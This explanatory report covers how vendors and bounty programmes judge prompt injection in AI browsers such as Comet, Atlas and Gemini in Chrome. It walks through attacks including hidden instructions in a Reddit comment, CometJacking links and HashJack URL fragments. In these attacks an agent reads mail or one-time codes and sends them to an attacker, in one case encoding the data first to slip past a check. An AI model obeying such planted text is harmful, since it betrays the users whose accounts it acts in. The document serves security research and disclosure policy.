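# How Bug Bounties and Vendors Treat Prompt Injection in AI Browsers: Scope, Severity, Fixes and Disclosure

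## AI browsers, prompt injection and the path of a bug report

An agentic browser is a web browser whose built-in AI can read pages and act on them (click, type, navigate) with the user's logged-in accounts. The AI search company Perplexity makes one called Comet. OpenAI launched another, ChatGPT Atlas, on 21 October 2025, and built it on Chromium, the open-source engine behind Google's Chrome, as Axios reported in *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). OpenAI later scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved its agent features into ChatGPT, as it explained in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*. Google has put its Gemini model into Chrome, Microsoft has put Copilot into Edge, and Anthropic offers its Claude model as a Chrome extension.

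During 2025, security researchers reported that text on a web page or in a link could make these assistants act on an attacker's behalf. This technique, called prompt injection, uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. The researchers reported their findings as they would any software flaw, to the vendors and their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Researchers and vendors often disagreed about whether a finding was a vulnerability, how serious it was, whether a fix had worked and when to disclose it publicly.

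### What the agent adds to the browser

An ordinary browser fetches a page, displays it and waits for the user to read and click. In an agentic browser, the user can type a goal into a side panel, such as booking a flight, and the agent plans the steps and carries them out on the page. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another component that matters for security, the interaction history. It records the user's instructions and the agent's observations and replies, so whatever the agent read on one page stays available to it on the next.

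The agent needs wide access to be useful. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, OpenAI invited new users to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history. Comet's assistant has tools to fetch web addresses, control the browser and search the browsing history, according to Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, which describes a security test that Perplexity paid for in April 2025, before Comet's launch.

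How far the access goes depends on the product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026 and found that all of them could read a page as the logged-in user sees it. Atlas in its agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet also read frames embedded from a different site. Brave's assistant Leo, Copilot in Edge and Firefox's AI mode did not. Some of these limits come from the browser's design and others from the model's training, and testing did not always show which.

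### Why a page can steer the model

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page as one sequence of text, and it has learned to act on instructions wherever they occur in that sequence. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, identifies this mixing of trusted and untrusted text as the core of the problem.

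Perplexity's Comet browser showed the simplest case. When a user asked for a summary, Comet passed part of the page to the model without separating the user's words from the site's, as Chaikin and Sahib explained in *Agentic Browser Security*. An attacker who could put text on the page could therefore give the assistant instructions, even in text a person wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white background or a comment in the page's code. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, a browser company that competes with Perplexity and was building its own agent.

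They recommended that browsers separate the user's words from the page's. Willison replied that this is much harder than it sounds, because the model still receives both as text, and an attacker can write text that imitates the separators. The Trail of Bits audit supports his point. Two of the four techniques that worked on Comet used page text disguised as system instructions or as a message from the user, and every demonstration sent the user's Gmail messages to the testers' server. One demonstration succeeded only because the testers had made spelling mistakes. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the text as fraudulent and ignored it. Such a failure would be hard to trace to a faulty line of code.

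When OpenAI released Atlas, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks*.

### Injection and jailbreaks

In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions into the model's input box. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user puts the instructions in content that the model reads for the user, such as a web page, an email or a link. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its rules, with no third-party victim.

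Prompt injection through links is awkward to classify. *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) describes an attack called CometJacking, in which a web address contains instructions that Comet treats as a query typed by the user, although the user only clicked a link. This counts as indirect injection because the attacker wrote the instructions and the user is harmed.

Definitions of jailbreaking vary. Roesner and Kohlbrenner use the term for any prompt, from a user or through an injection, that gets an agent to do what its training or instructions forbid, and they point out that a jailbreak can make a successful injection more powerful. For bounty purposes, who is harmed matters more than the label. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for vendors, illustrates its review procedure in its *Managed Triage Guide* (2023) with reports that a flaw can make a service unavailable. If the researcher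 cannot show an effect on other users, Bugcrowd closes the report as Not Applicable, meaning that it shows no security issue. A researcher who hijacks a stranger's browser can show an effect on another user, but one who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own account cannot.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers contain hostile pages mainly through the same-origin policy, which stops scripts on a page from reading data that belongs to another origin. A page's origin is its scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Under this policy, a malicious site in one tab cannot read the bank account open in the next.

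The policy restricts only scripts, so a user who copies a figure from the bank's page and pastes it into a forum doesn't violate it. An agent can move the same data without triggering the browser's check on scripts, because it reads the bank's page through the user's own session and types into the forum as the user would. In that case, though, no person chose to move the data. Trail of Bits made the same point about access in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), noting that the agent holds the user's data and credentials and that an attacker who controls it can reach whatever the browser can reach.

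Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways this goes wrong. The first involves no attacker: a page embeds a frame from another site, the user asks for a summary in a text box on the outer page, and the agent summarises everything it can see, including the frame. In the second, an attacker's text on one page gets the agent to write out content in its memory from another page, so the text acts like a malicious script. They tested five agentic browsers and six underlying models and found violations of both kinds.

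Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Using test pages, they carried out this kind of theft on Atlas in agent mode. For Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they showed only that the theft would be possible if an injection succeeded. Even then, it would work only if the sensitive site allowed other pages to embed it and had loose cookie settings.

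Part of the fix can be made outside the model. Wang and colleagues changed an open-source agentic browser so that it labels each piece of data with its origin and asks the user before the agent writes that data to a different origin. Violations on their benchmark fell to zero, and the browser ran about 2 to 6 per cent slower. The model was still as easy to persuade. This is a model-level weakness, meaning a flaw in how the language model behaves rather than in the code around it.

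### From submission to publication

A bug bounty programme is a vendor's standing offer to pay for reports of flaws that fall within its published rules. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a channel for reporting flaws, with or without payment. Each has a scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw it accepts.

A researcher first submits a written report of the flaw. On Bugcrowd, according to its *Submission overview*, the report names the affected product and web address, describes the flaw and its possible impact, and gives steps to reproduce it along with a proof of concept. A vendor may decline a report if the proof is incomplete. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that OpenAI declined theirs because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack.

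The next step is triage, the first review, in which someone reproduces the reported bug, accepts or closes the report, and rates it. A vendor can do this itself or leave it to a platform such as Bugcrowd, whose engineers are the first to review nearly every report. They check that the report is in scope, look for duplicates, reproduce the result, ask the researcher for any missing information, and describe the flaw and its impact for the vendor. In 2023, Bugcrowd aimed to look at the most urgent reports within one day and finish triaging them within two. Its targets for all other reports were three days and seven. The vendor still decides whether to accept the report, approves the payment, and fixes the bug.

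Every report ends up with a status, and much of the quarrelling over AI browsers is about which one it should have been. These are Bugcrowd's, as the company defines them for vendors in *Assigning Submission Statuses*:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Unresolved | A valid issue that the vendor needs to fix; if the programme pays, the vendor should pay now |
| Resolved | A valid issue that the vendor has fixed |
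| Informational | The reviewer can reproduce the issue, but the vendor will not fix it |
| Out of Scope | The report falls outside the programme's published criteria |
| Not Reproducible | The reviewer could not reproduce the issue |
| Not Applicable | The report does not apply to the vendor's product |

Bugcrowd has classified Informational inconsistently. The table follows its guidance for vendors, which lists the status among accepted reports, but *Understanding substates* lists it among rejected ones, as a valid finding whose risk the business accepts. Vendors of AI browsers have given responses similar to several of the statuses in the table. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers from Zenity presented flaws in five AI browsers. Google patched everything they had reported and paid them $1,000. The other vendors replied that they could not reproduce some of the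 flaws, did not think them worth fixing or had seen them before, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026).

A report that passes triage gets a severity rating. Bugcrowd rates flaws from P1, the most critical, to P5, starting from a published list of baseline ratings for common types of flaw, though the final rating can differ. Vendors elsewhere often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its properties. The rating generally determines the size of the payment. Bugcrowd wants vendors to accept and reward a validated report within two weeks, and said in 2023 that 90 per cent of programmes did so. Researchers can appeal when a report is closed. If Bugcrowd wrongly marked a report Not Applicable and a later report of the same flaw earned money, Bugcrowd pays the first researcher from its own fund.

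The vendor then fixes the flaw and can ask Bugcrowd to test the fix. If someone can still reproduce the issue after the vendor marks it Resolved, Bugcrowd treats the new report as a separate finding eligible for its own reward.

Some flaws also receive a CVE, a public identifier for one specific vulnerability. Organisations called numbering authorities assign these identifiers, and many are vendors covering their own products. The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026, after the reports of 2025. The authority with the best-fitting scope, often the vendor, has the first chance to assign an identifier. If a flaw is already public and that authority refuses or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another authority assign the identifier.

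Under those rules, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An authority may not reject a flaw solely because the technology is AI. However, it should normally not count a bypass of "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation techniques as a vulnerability, and a vendor might well describe its prompt injection filters that way. If an authority cannot reach a clear decision, it should lean towards assigning an identifier.

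Under coordinated disclosure, researchers report a bug to the vendor first and publish only after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC says in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* that the purpose is to reduce the attacker's advantage while the vendor works on a remedy. The terms of bounty programmes usually require researchers to wait until the vendor has developed, tested and released a remedy, according to the software industry association BSA. The CVE Program does not prescribe a disclosure policy. Coordination needs a willing vendor, and Trail of Bits left product names out of its 2026 article partly because the vendors had declined to take part.

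### The reports of 2025

- **25 July:** Brave reports an indirect prompt injection in Comet to Perplexity; Chaikin and Sahib publish it on 20 August.
- **4 October:** The security company LayerX publishes Gispan's account of CometJacking.
- **21 October:** Hours after the launch of Atlas, Brave publishes injections through screenshots in Comet and through page visits in Fellou, another agentic browser.
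- **By 23 October:** Users demonstrate injections against Atlas, one of them through the clipboard, as Nolan reports.
- **By the end of November:** Cato Networks publishes HashJack, which places instructions after the # sign in a link; ActiveFence and SquareX, two other security companies, publish reports of their own.

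## Whether a hijacked AI assistant counts as a vulnerability

Vendors and researchers disagree about whether someone who steers an AI assistant has found a flaw in the product or merely used it as built. Between August and early October 2025, reviewers closed prompt injection reports about Perplexity's Comet from three security companies, Cato Networks, LayerX and ActiveFence, as Not Applicable. In August, a fourth company, Hacktron, reported a scripting flaw that gave an attacker much the same power over Comet, and Perplexity patched it within a day.

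### The vendors' case

The vendors' argument rests on the idea of a security boundary, a separation that a vendor promises to enforce, such as the same-origin policy. Crossing one counts as a vulnerability. No browser company promises that a web page won't influence a summary of that page, and a summary without that influence would be worthless. Google takes this position in Chromium's security FAQ. Chrome's AI features may use a page's text, images and embedded frames, so Google expects the page to affect their output. "Controlling the AI output is, by itself, not a security issue", it writes, unless a reporter can demonstrate further harm to a user.

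Chrome also has filters against harmful actions and hidden text. Google does not count a failure to remove hidden text as a vulnerability, because it considers it impossible to catch every case. It also writes that its rules for acceptable output "do not form a security boundary." On this view, a filter that usually works reduces risk but guarantees nothing, so bypassing it is not in itself a vulnerability. The CVE Program's 2026 rule on "inherently imperfect" mitigations rests on similar reasoning.

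Google applied this view to HashJack, Cato's technique of hiding instructions in a link to a genuine site. When someone opens the link and asks the browser's assistant a question, the answer can include the attacker's material, such as a fake support number or a false medicine dose. Google classified this as intended behaviour. Vitaly Simonovich, the Cato researcher who reported HashJack, says in Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* that Google does not treat control of model output, misleading responses or even harmful instructions as security vulnerabilities, and that it described the effect as "social engineering".

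The comparison is partly fair, since web pages have always been able to display a false phone number and nobody calls that a browser bug. But a user who distrusts an unfamiliar page has less reason to distrust the browser's own assistant on their bank's real site. Simonovich (2025) makes this his main complaint in *HashJack*, where the page is clean, the address is genuine, and the assistant's suggestion looks like part of the site.

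Google has a separate category for harms that come with a feature. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an "abuse risk" as a feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. For example, a social app might let people import their contacts to find friends, and someone could use that feature to look up millions of numbers and build a spam list. Google wants vulnerabilities fixed, but for an abuse risk it often keeps the feature and adds protections that stop people from exploiting it at scale, such as a limit on lookups. Prompt injection fits the description fairly well, since an assistant that reads web pages has to read pages that strangers wrote.

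Vendors can still take a problem seriously when they call it an abuse risk. In October 2023, Google's abuse rules already accepted reports of prompt injections that victims cannot see and that change their accounts or assets, but excluded jailbreaks in the researcher's own session (Google, 2023). Cato reported HashJack to Google's Chrome programme and then, at Google's direction, to the abuse programme, which closed it as Won't Fix (Intended Behavior), meaning that Google considers the behaviour intentional and will not change it. Google therefore treated HashJack in Chrome as neither a vulnerability nor an abuse risk.

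There is also a practical argument against treating each successful injection as a bug. In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, Schneier (2025) calls prompt injection a fundamental property of current language models. He writes that the possible attacks are infinite and can't be blocked as a class, so a company that patches one wording still faces all the others. A new injection disguised as a game, which LayerX presented in 2026, supports his argument. Harper, in *BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data*, lists six products on which it worked, including Comet, Atlas and Claude's Chrome extension. When Harper wrote, only OpenAI had fixed it.

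Google gave a related reason when it launched a dedicated AI bounty programme in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google does not believe a bounty is the right way to handle content problems. It directs such reports to feedback tools inside each product, where they can include the model and the context. The programme excludes prompt injection as such but accepts attacks that change or leak a victim's data.

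### The researchers' case

Researchers reply that a browser agent does more than produce text, since whoever steers it gains the user's access. Brave researchers Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated this on Comet with a Reddit comment. When a user asked for a summary of the post, instructions in the comment made the assistant read a one-time login code in the user's Gmail and post it, with the user's email address, as a reply, without any further action by the user. An attacker could then use the code and address to take over the user's Perplexity account.

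The same-origin policy would have stopped a script in that comment from reading Gmail. Chaikin and Sahib conclude that the policy becomes "effectively useless" once an assistant follows a page's instructions, as does cross-origin resource sharing, which lets a site permit chosen other sites to read its data. By this argument, the attacker has crossed an old and well-defined security boundary.

The Reddit case also fits badly with the idea of social engineering. Social engineering works on a person, who could in principle notice something odd and stop, but here the user asked for a summary and never had a decision to make. Another security company, Zenity, described an attack on Comet in which the user asked the agent to handle a calendar invite. The agent sent local files to the attacker while returning the expected answer, so the result gave the user no sign of the attack, according to Help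 Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026).

Zenity's chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, called this "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". Google also regards some risks as inherent in a feature, but if the feature is useful, it thinks those risks call for safeguards and does not class them as vulnerabilities. Schneier concludes that AI systems are not ready to be personal assistants. Much of this disagreement is about what calling something a vulnerability commits a vendor to. If a vulnerability is a defect that the vendor can find and remove, susceptibility to injection does not qualify, because nobody knows how to remove it from a model.

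Vendors can, however, limit what a hijacked agent does. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* explains that none of Zenity's attacks used a traditional software flaw and that Comet stayed within its intended capabilities throughout. Perplexity still changed Comet's code to block all access to local files. The change made the model no harder to steer, but it in effect created a security boundary, so any way of getting Comet to open a local file would now be an ordinary vulnerability. It is hard to argue that a risk is simply part of the feature when the vendor can remove the worst of it with a rule in the code.

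The researchers' argument is much weaker for an assistant that only writes text. When Cato tested HashJack on Comet, the hidden instructions made the assistant send the user's account details to an outside server in the background. In Cato's tests, Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome displayed false text and links but never sent out account details, and Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link. Google's verdict on HashJack is therefore easier to defend for Chrome than it would have been for Comet.

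### The CometJacking report

LayerX reported CometJacking, a data theft attack, to Perplexity in August 2025. Perplexity first responded that the attack had no impact.

The attack used Perplexity links that open a conversation with the question already filled in. LayerX wrote links whose question told the assistant to collect what it knew about the user and send it to a server LayerX controlled. One link copied messages from the user's connected email account, and another took calendar invites. The user only had to click the link, and LayerX says a website could also silently redirect visitors to one.

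According to LayerX, Perplexity tried to prevent this by keeping the contents of web pages apart from the assistant's memory of the user and by checking outgoing data for sensitive information. The link drew directly on the memory, and the instructions told the assistant to encode the data first, which got it past the check. LayerX could argue that it had defeated two protections that Perplexity had deliberately built. Perplexity could answer that the check on outgoing data was the kind of imperfect filter that vendors do not treat as a boundary.

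LayerX submitted its findings to Perplexity on 27 and 28 August. Perplexity replied that this was "a simple prompt injection" with no impact and closed the matter as Not Applicable (Toulas, 2025, *CommetJacking attack tricks Comet browser into stealing emails*, BleepingComputer).

Google also excludes injections that have no further effect, so the verdict rested on a common principle. The disagreement was over whether LayerX had shown any harm. Its published account describes private email arriving on an outside server, which is harm by any vendor's definition. Perplexity had reason to know that this could happen, since Trail of Bits had extracted Gmail messages from Comet during its audit. Either the reviewer of LayerX's report did not know about that work, or the report did not make clear that CometJacking had the same result.

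Perplexity later gave the second explanation. Toulas's article appeared on 3 October and LayerX's own post on 4 October. On 7 October, a Perplexity spokesperson said that LayerX had worded its report poorly and had not answered requests for clarification, according to the TIME article *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025). The spokesperson added that Perplexity had "later identified the issue independently and patched it", that nobody had exploited it, and that the company was working to prevent such miscommunication.

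Perplexity changed the product and stopped saying there was nothing to fix, but it gave no date for the patch. The two companies' accounts of their correspondence differ. LayerX's post mentions the rejection but no requests for clarification. Akamai has since bought LayerX, and the copy now on its website still records only the rejection, under Gispan's name. Both accounts could be true if Perplexity asked for clarification, got no answer and then closed the report. Whether Perplexity found the flaw independently is harder to check, and it matters to the researchers because independent discovery would mean the fix came from the work of Perplexity's own staff.

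Two other verdicts changed in the same week. ActiveFence had reported that hidden text on a page or in a Google document could make Comet display a fake upgrade notice linking to a phishing page. Perplexity marked the report "non-applicable" on 25 September, and ActiveFence published on 6 October. On 9 October Perplexity reclassified the finding as "Markdown/HTML Injection" and raised its severity, according to the timeline in ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025). The new label describes a familiar web flaw, in which an attacker's formatted text or links appear inside a display that users trust. The attack had not changed, but it now fit a category the reviewers already used.

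On 10 October Perplexity also acknowledged that it had mishandled Cato's HashJack report, which Bugcrowd had closed in August after failing to identify a security impact. Press coverage could explain why Perplexity changed its position on CometJacking, and perhaps on ActiveFence's finding. It explains the HashJack reversal less well, because Cato did not publish HashJack until late November, though the CometJacking coverage may have led Perplexity to review its other closed reports.

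### Two conventional bugs

Hacktron found a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run their own script on a page as though the site had written it. Much of Comet's assistant runs in a built-in browser extension, which accepted commands from any page under Perplexity's domain. On one of those pages, a crafted link could run an attacker's script. The script could then tell the extension to open any other site and report its contents, or start the agent on a task of the attacker's choosing. The researchers used the flaw to read Gmail and to change a Perplexity username.

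Hacktron reported the flaw on 19 August 2025, coincidentally the day Bugcrowd closed the HashJack report. Perplexity released a patch on 20 August, Hacktron confirmed the next day that it worked, and Perplexity paid $6,000, according to Hacktron's *Securing Perplexity’s AI Browser from a One-Click UXSS* (2025).

Hacktron's attack and CometJacking are almost the same for the victim, since both begin with a click on a link and end with a stranger getting private email. But Hacktron's script read another site's data, which the same-origin policy forbids. It relied on a page that ran outside script and an extension that accepted commands from too many pages, and a developer can find and correct both mistakes in the code. CometJacking relied on a language model following an attacker's text, which can't be traced to a particular line of code.

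CometJacking was nevertheless closer to Hacktron's bug than the phrase "a simple prompt injection" suggests. Comet itself presented the words in the link as the user's question, so the model did not mistake a page's text for the user's request. The failure was in the product's design, and the vendor could fix it without changing the model, for instance by showing the question and waiting for the user to press Enter.

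The reports may have been treated differently partly because of how they arrived, as well as because of the type of flaw. Hacktron went directly to Perplexity's security staff, writing to the security address and contacting the security lead on Twitter. The other two reports went through a queue. ActiveFence used the public bounty programme, and Cato opened a case with Bugcrowd after failing to reach Perplexity.

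Google's handling of a bug in Chrome's Gemini panel shows more exactly where a vendor may place a boundary. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found that a browser extension with basic permissions could insert its own code into the Gemini web app while it ran in Chrome's side panel. Chrome deliberately lets extensions do this to the same app in an ordinary tab, since ad blockers work in a similar way, and an attacker gains little from it there. In the side panel, however, Chrome gives the app powers that no web page has, including access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. An extension that took over the panel gained them too.

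Unit 42 writes that this difference in where the app loads separates by-design behaviour from a security flaw. Google evidently agreed. It reproduced the problem, which Unit 42 had reported on 23 October 2025, and issued a fix in early January 2026. The flaw was assigned CVE-2026-0628 and rated High. Nobody disputed that it was a bug, but the fix took about ten weeks, compared with one day in the Hacktron case, so even conventional bugs are not always fixed quickly.

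The researchers make the same kind of argument about prompt injection. Influencing the text of an ordinary web page is harmless and expected, but influencing a component that holds the user's privileges is a way to gain those privileges. Unit 42's code and Brave's Reddit comment both reached a privileged component from a place that should not have had access to it. The vendors' best reply is that Chrome can enforce a rule about which code runs in the panel, but no vendor can enforce a rule about which sentences affect a model.

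A vendor may blame the user even in conventional cases. In November 2025 SquareX published an attack on Comet in which a malicious extension impersonated one of the browser's own extensions. Perplexity told SecurityWeek that this was "fake security research" and that any risk lay in people being "phished and convinced to manually load malware", but it still added protections. Unit 42's attack also required a malicious extension, but the extension needed only basic permissions to gain powers that Chrome denies to all extensions.

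### The line in the Chrome Security FAQ

Google has since written down how it sorts reports about AI in its browser. Windows Report's *Google Quietly Sets New AI Security Rules in Chrome* found that an archived copy of the Chrome Security FAQ from late August 2025 had no section on AI features, so Google published the section after Cato had reported HashJack. Its main entries are these:

| What the reporter shows | Google's position |
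|---|---|
| A prompt typed by the user produces inappropriate output | Not a security issue |
| Someone tricks a user into entering a malicious prompt | Not a security issue, because Chrome treats what people enter as trusted |
| A web address or page content, even invisible content, influences the output | Expected; a security issue only if the reporter demonstrates further harm to a user |
| The output contains links that would leak information if followed | No new kind of attack, because the user has to act before Chrome follows them |
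| Page content makes an AI feature take unintended actions or leak information | Possibly a security issue; report it to Chrome's security team |
| Page content makes a script run inside an AI feature | Report it to Chrome's security team |

If LayerX had found CometJacking in Chrome, the instructions in the web address would not count as a vulnerability by themselves, because Google expects addresses to influence the output. But LayerX also showed that the attack caused further harm by sending email and calendar data to its server. The exclusion for links that leak data would not apply, because the user did not have to follow a second link. The FAQ's entry on harmful actions refers to page content, which CometJacking did not use, but Google's answer there covers indirect prompt injections in general.

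A vendor that wanted to reject the report would have to rely on the rule about tricked users. Google explains that rule by saying that many people copy and paste text and web addresses as they use Chrome's features. Clicking a link that contains a question is similar to pasting one, but a person who pastes a prompt can see the text and chooses to submit it, whereas a CometJacking victim sees a link and may not even click it if a site redirects them. On a fair reading, the report belongs with Chrome's security team.

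Google's rule would therefore have supported LayerX's view that CometJacking was a vulnerability, but it would not have prevented the dispute. Perplexity's reviewer also asked whether the injection did any harm, and concluded from the report that it did not. A clearer rule does not help when a reviewer misreads the evidence or a researcher presents it badly. The FAQ's practical requirements are more useful here. Google asks for a recording that shows the problem from a fresh session, all the files used, and the model version. Perplexity would have found it difficult to close a report as having no impact if the report included a recording of the user's email arriving on an outside server. Google also keeps some discretion, since it says only that such injections "may be considered" security issues and does not explain which ones would not qualify.

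The FAQ clearly excludes misleading or unsafe text output as a vulnerability, though the researchers still object. This exclusion covers HashJack's false medicine dose, even though a patient who followed the advice could be seriously harmed. The exclusion for links would probably also cover the phishing notice that ActiveFence got Comet to display, which Perplexity eventually accepted as a security flaw.

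The FAQ's last entry makes Google's position on text harder to defend. Google wants reports of pages that can run a script inside Chrome's assistant. Unit 42 listed phishing among the things it could do by taking over the Gemini panel, explaining that users trust what appears there because the panel is part of the browser. A prompt injection can put the same false message in the same panel, where users have the same reasons to believe it, but Google would call that social engineering.

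## What bounty programmes accept and exclude

The Chrome FAQ covers what Google treats as a security bug. A bounty programme's rules also determine whether a company will review a finding and what it will pay. In 2025 those rules differed widely on prompt injection, and some did not mention it. By mid-2026 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had written roughly the same test. They pay when an attacker's text makes an assistant act in another person's account or give away that person's data, but not when the only result is objectionable text or the only person affected is the one who typed the prompt.

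The Browser Company, a smaller company that makes the browsers Arc and Dia, has the most explicit rules. It accepts a prompt injection report only if the injection demonstrably harms a user by automatically sending out sensitive data or by taking unauthorised actions as that user. Its listed exclusions include misinformation, data that the assistant reads but never sends to an attacker, text that the assistant can see and the user cannot, and output that varies from one run to the next.

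| Programme and date of rules | Accepts | Excludes | Proof required | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty (copy from November 2025) | Model problems only if they have a verifiable security impact on a covered service | Jailbreaks, harmful text, hallucinations, code run inside the sandbox | Evidence of that impact | $20,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Third-party injection that hijacks a victim's agent | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable harm | An attack that works reliably | $7,500 |
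| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program (October 2025) | Attacks, including indirect injection, that change or steal a victim's data | Jailbreaks, direct injection, content problems | Harm to a victim's account or data | $20,000 |
| Google, Chrome's agent (December 2025) | Breaches of the agent's security boundaries | Control of the AI's output with no further harm | A recording from a fresh session, the files used and the model version | $20,000 |
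| Microsoft Copilot bounty, including Copilot Mode in Edge (April 2026) | Flaws of at least Moderate severity | Injection that affects only the attacker; content problems | Steps that work on the latest version, and the conversation's ID | $30,000 |
| Anthropic bounty (May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | A working proof of concept | No maximum in the policy text |
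| The Browser Company (March 2026) | Injection that automatically steals data or acts as the user | Misinformation, hidden text, inconsistent output | Verifiable steps and a specific harm | No maximum in the policy text |
| Perplexity | No criteria on its help page | No criteria on its help page | No criteria on its help page | No maximum on its help page; it paid $6,000 for one Comet flaw |

### OpenAI's two programmes

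OpenAI opened its main public bounty in April 2023 and runs it on Bugcrowd. By March 2026 it had rewarded 409 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. In a copy of the rules from November 2025, OpenAI said model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. It excluded jailbreaks, harmful text and hallucinations, and sent researchers to a feedback form, with no payment for reports.

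That section does not mention prompt injection. It lists issues with the content of prompts and responses as "strictly out of scope" unless they have a directly verifiable security impact on a covered service. An injection that made Atlas send out a user's email could have qualified under this exception, but researchers had to infer that from a passage OpenAI placed between two warnings in capital letters.

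OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of 25 March 2026 accepts abuse and safety risks even if they do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026), so a reviewer can pay for a finding without first deciding whether it is one. The programme's first category is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent in at least half of attempts and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. OpenAI names browser agents in that entry, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists Atlas among the targets. The programme also covers ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products", so Atlas's agent features should have stayed in scope after Atlas closed in August 2026.

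OpenAI still excludes jailbreaks, although it runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent. For flaws outside its listed categories, it may still pay if a report shows a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Its older rules excluded model problems altogether because they lacked a direct fix.

OpenAI offers less for prompt injection than for conventional bugs. SecurityWeek reports a maximum of $7,500, for a consistently reproducible, high-severity flaw whose report also recommends clear mitigations. The November 2025 copy of the security bounty's rules lists rewards of up to $20,000. OpenAI's two review teams can move reports between the programmes, so an injection with severe consequences might still qualify for the higher rewards, but OpenAI does not promise this.

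### How OpenAI answered reports on Atlas

The best-documented report on Atlas concerned its code. Atlas let any page on OpenAI's own domains use Mojo, Chromium's internal messaging system, which Chromium normally reserves for the browser's own pages. Hacktron found a scripting flaw on OpenAI's forum site that let it watch the address of every tab the user opened. Some of those addresses contain temporary login codes for sites such as GitHub, so an attacker could take over accounts. Hacktron also tried to make the agent send out the victim's email, which had worked on Comet, but it failed on Atlas.

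Hacktron submitted the report through Bugcrowd on 23 October 2025, two days after Atlas launched. OpenAI acknowledged it and released a fix the same day, then paid $5,000 on 28 October. Perplexity responded just as quickly to Hacktron's Comet report, but both flaws were in the code, so the two cases are weak evidence of how quickly vendors respond to prompt injection.

Less is documented about how OpenAI handles injection. When users posted the first demonstrations against Atlas on social media, OpenAI pointed to comments by its security chief, Dane Stuckey, according to Nolan's *Fortune* article. In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. At about the same time it shipped stronger safeguards and a new version of the agent's model trained on attacks, explaining that its own automated testing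 had uncovered a new class of injections. OpenAI treated injection as a serious risk but addressed it mainly through its own testing and retraining, with the bounty playing a minor role.

An earlier case suggests that OpenAI would act on an outside report if there was something in the product it could change. In April 2025 the security company Tenable reported that a link could open ChatGPT with an attacker's question already submitted, much as CometJacking did in Comet four months later. After Tenable wrote a second time, OpenAI began releasing a fix on 22 April and finished on 30 April. Part of the fix used a browser signal about which site a request came from to stop automatic submission, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*. Perplexity's reviewer closed the report of a similar link as Not Applicable.

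There appears to be no published case in which OpenAI closed a report of a working Atlas injection as showing no security issue. The nearest is the report from Roesner and Kohlbrenner, which OpenAI declined because it lacked a complete attack. The researchers had shown the parts of the attack separately. The comparison with Perplexity rests on few cases, because Atlas was available for less than ten months and demonstrations on social media do not test a company's triage.

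### Google's two tests

Google has excluded jailbreaks since it first wrote bug bounty rules for AI in 2023. A year later it gave three reasons in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be an infinite number of jailbreaks.

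Only the first of those reasons clearly separates jailbreaks from indirect injection. Attackers can also reword an injection endlessly, and reviewers would have the same trouble with duplicates. Unlike a jailbreak, indirect injection has a victim, and Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program, launched in October 2025, pays according to what happens to that victim. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

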